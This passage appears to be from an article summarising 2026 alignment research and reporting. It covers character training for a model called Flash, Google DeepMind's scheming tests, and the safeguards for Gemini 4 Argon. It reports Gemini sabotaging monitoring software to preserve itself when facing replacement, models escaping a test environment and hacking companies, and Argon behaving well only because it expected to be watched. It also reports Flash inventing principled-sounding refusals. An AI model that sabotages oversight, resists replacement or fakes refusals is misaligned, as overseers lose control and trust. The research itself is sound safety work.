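The training chats were all single exchanges, so the team tested Flash in four situations that looked different. In the first, a user described delusions that grew over several turns, and the model was supposed to avoid confirming them. In the second, the model used tools under pressure to perform well, which conflicted with acting ethically. The third was a version of the blackmail scenario, and in the fourth, an auditor model increased the pressure over five turns. Training on the chats improved behaviour in these settings too.

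Midtraining was much better than training only on chats at teaching Flash to state the traits. When the team asked open questions such as "What are three important values?", the midtrained models' answers matched the list more closely. But the early midtrained models didn't reliably show the traits in conversation, so asking a chatbot about its values is a poor test of how it will behave.

Synthetic chats can also teach a model behaviour that nobody intended. To encourage Flash to check what a user wants, the team generated examples in which the assistant asks the user to clarify a vague request. Each example was reasonable, but there were so many that Flash began asking users to clarify all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?". The researchers then wrote a program that searches a whole dataset for such repeated patterns before training.

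They used it to look for a possible cause of the delusion test results. Many chats opened by validating the user's feelings, which might lead a model to accept the user's beliefs as well. Without those chats, the share of Flash's replies with such an opening fell from 26% to 20%, but it confirmed delusions about as often as before. Removing chats that opened with direct agreement or disagreement lowered the share of replies that opened that way from 52% to 41%. In both cases the opening remained more than three quarters as common as before, though some of what remained may come from the ordinary SFT data.

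The team also tried DPO on pairs of responses, one written with the trait and one without. Flash mostly learned to make the rejected responses extremely unlikely, without making the preferred ones more likely. A variant that limits this effect sometimes did slightly better than SFT, but it was so hard to tune that the team advises against it.

Midtraining took many weeks to get right and often damaged the model's other abilities. The synthetic chats contained no tool use, so Flash sometimes got worse at using tools. A model that can't send an email may make up a reason for not sending it, and this can look like a principled refusal in a safety test. Mixing in ordinary SFT data helped considerably.

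A commenter on the post raised a deeper objection, that a model could learn to tell pleasant stories about itself while doing something else, such as hacking its monitoring. Two of the four tests partly address this by scoring what the model does with tools. The commenter wanted a harder test, in which developers train a model on the positive stories while also using large amounts of reinforcement learning to make it pursue goals.

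### Automated tests for sabotage

A model that works as a coding agent may have access to the programs that monitor it. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* describes two ways Google DeepMind tested whether Gemini would sabotage such programs.

The first is Gram, short for Gauging Realistic Agentic Misbehavior. An auditor, itself a language model, simulates a workplace for Gemini from one of 17 scenarios. In some, misbehaving would help a model gain power or preserve itself. In others, sabotage would help with a legitimate task but break a limit the user hasn't stated. Gram builds on Petri, the tool that also supplied the alignment dilemmas. Petri's auditors try to provoke bad behaviour and sometimes begin the model's reply with a harmful thought, so Gram adds a neutral auditor that only simulates the setting and observes.

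Gemini models misbehaved in about 2–3% of the simulations, and in up to 8% when an auditor tried to provoke them. The researchers found two main causes. Gemini sometimes recognised that a scenario was fictional and played the part of a misaligned AI. It also pursued some goals so hard that it ignored limits the user had only implied, and this tendency seems to grow as the models become more capable.

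An investigator agent then looked for the details that triggered the behaviour. In one scenario, Gemini summarises a budget spreadsheet that recommends replacing the model, and it sometimes acts to protect itself. Deleting a sentence about wiping the model's weights reduced sabotage from 6.2% to 0.2%. Deleting the description of Gemini as a powerful agent in a sandbox also reduced sabotage.

A few dramatic words caused most of the trouble. In a reply to a reader, one of the researchers argued that when a model's behaviour depends so heavily on trigger phrases, that is a misalignment problem in itself rather than good news, since nobody can keep every such phrase out of real work.

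Gemini also sometimes recognised that it was in a test. Usually this made it behave more safely, but sometimes it behaved worse, for example because it concluded that it was supposed to demonstrate its ability to deceive. Test scores can therefore understate or overstate how often it misbehaves. Suppose Gemini recognises 400 of 1,000 simulations as tests and misbehaves in 3% of the other 600. If it misbehaves in 1% of the 400, the measured rate is 2.2%, which is too low. At 6%, the measured rate is 4.2%, which is too high. The researchers declined to say which effect was larger overall for Gemini, because the answer would depend on the choice of scenarios.

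Their second method uses honeypots instead of simulation. In computer security, a honeypot is a system that lures attackers in order to detect them. These honeypots were coding tasks in Google's real internal safety software. In one, Gemini reviews changes that include an upgrade to a monitor for scheming models. A misaligned model might find an excuse to cancel the upgrade, which an honest reviewer has no reason to undermine.

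None of the three Gemini models tested schemed without a prompt that encouraged it. The researchers added prompts that urged the model to be more goal-directed or more aware of its situation. Without a secret goal, only 2 of 10 such prompts led to scheming, and only in Gemini 3.1 Pro. When the researchers gave Gemini 3.1 Pro a secret goal, such as winning legal personhood for language models, it schemed more often on every honeypot. This is a useful check that the tests can catch a model with bad aims, since otherwise finding no scheming would not be evidence that a model lacks them.

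The models rarely mentioned that the honeypots might be tests. A reader pointed out that the UK AI Security Institute had found much higher awareness in similar evaluations by showing a model a test and a real task together and asking which was which. The researchers expected this method to raise Gemini's measured awareness too, but said it gives only an upper limit, since a model in real use isn't told that one of two tasks is a test.

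They conclude that current Gemini models aren't "coherently misaligned", meaning that their bad behaviour doesn't serve a consistent aim. The evidence supports this, though one researcher was unsure how much a willingness to play a misaligned AI differs from being very close to misaligned. Role-play can also have real effects, such as when an agent deletes a safeguard as part of a story.

### Safeguards for Gemini 4 Argon

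Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026 and published its safety findings in October. Mowshowitz says the model's training included data filtering, SFT and reinforcement learning, and complains that Google keeps the details vague to protect trade secrets. Reinforcement learning mattered little in the SFT-only comparison, but that comparison covered older models, and reinforcement learning may have mattered more for Argon.

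Free Press Journal's *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders* lists the safeguards in four areas:

| Problem | Google's safeguard |
|---|---|
| Misuse for cyberattacks or weapons | Defences that include monitoring the model's internal activity |
| Instructions hidden in emails or web pages | Better resistance than in any earlier Gemini, by Google's account |
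| Harmful actions by the model itself | Monitors that read its reasoning and actions and can stop it |
| Escape during training or testing | Sealed environments for high-risk work |

The last area already has a reported example. According to Engadget, the Wall Street Journal reported in September that Gemini models had escaped their testing environment and hacked three companies.

Google doesn't apply all of these safeguards to every user. It gave Argon first to a group of trusted cyber defenders, and Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026) reports that they and Google's own teams get a version without the cyber restrictions. Defenders have to find flaws before they can repair them, so a model that refuses to look for flaws is little use to them. But protection then depends much more on Google choosing trustworthy users than on Argon's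 refusals.

### Thresholds that Google can't rule out

Google measures severe risks against what it calls Critical Capability Levels. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* defines these as levels of ability at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the developer takes precautions. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* also includes a "tracked" level for stealth and situational awareness. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Google writes that it can't rule out that Argon, without safeguards, is approaching three of these levels:

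- Cyber Uplift Level 1, at which a model could give significant help to people planning high-impact cyberattacks.
- The first level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as far as biological information is concerned.
- The tracked level for stealth and situational awareness, at which a model could undermine or evade human oversight.

Google can't rule out that Argon has reached the levels, which is a weaker claim than saying that it has. The model may be very capable, or Google's tests may not be hard enough to tell. Either way, the company has to rely on the safeguards, since it can no longer argue that the model is too weak to be dangerous.

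Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is more reassuring about the risk that AI will speed up its own development. It finds no significant acceleration of the AI research process as a whole, though some parts of the work are becoming automated with people still involved.

### Argon's alignment and the choice of comparisons

The report assesses Argon's alignment, including whether it cheats on tasks or goes beyond what the user asked for, separately from its abilities. Mowshowitz summarises the results as mostly better than before. Argon invents facts less often and is less likely to push ahead with a task it can't do. Its resistance to hidden instructions may be the best of any current model.

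Argon also recognises tests much more often than its predecessors did, and Mowshowitz finds evidence both for and against this affecting its results. He quotes Argon deciding not to hijack a compiler, the program that turns source code into software, because "I will become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper". The decision is right, but the reason is less comforting because it might not apply when Argon expects no researcher to be watching.

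His complaint that Google alternates between Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro as the baseline matters because the choice can reverse a result. Suppose 3.1 Pro flatters users in 10% of conversations, 3.8 Flash in 4% and Argon in 6%. Argon looks like a clear improvement if the report compares it only with 3.1 Pro, but a user who switches from 3.8 Flash will get more flattery. Google could answer the complaint by publishing all three figures for every test.

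Mowshowitz also says he often couldn't tell what a score meant. For example, the model card states that the red-team results "satisfied required launch thresholds", which doesn't tell the reader how demanding the thresholds were.

For the largest risks, Google now relies more on "holistic" assessments, in which it runs many tests and then forms an overall judgement. This can reveal dangers that a fixed pass mark would miss because they only show when several results are read together, but it gives more discretion to a company that wants to release its product. Mowshowitz sees the same trend at OpenAI and Anthropic. He considers the three companies' decisions reasonable so far, but objects that none of them will commit to anything in advance.
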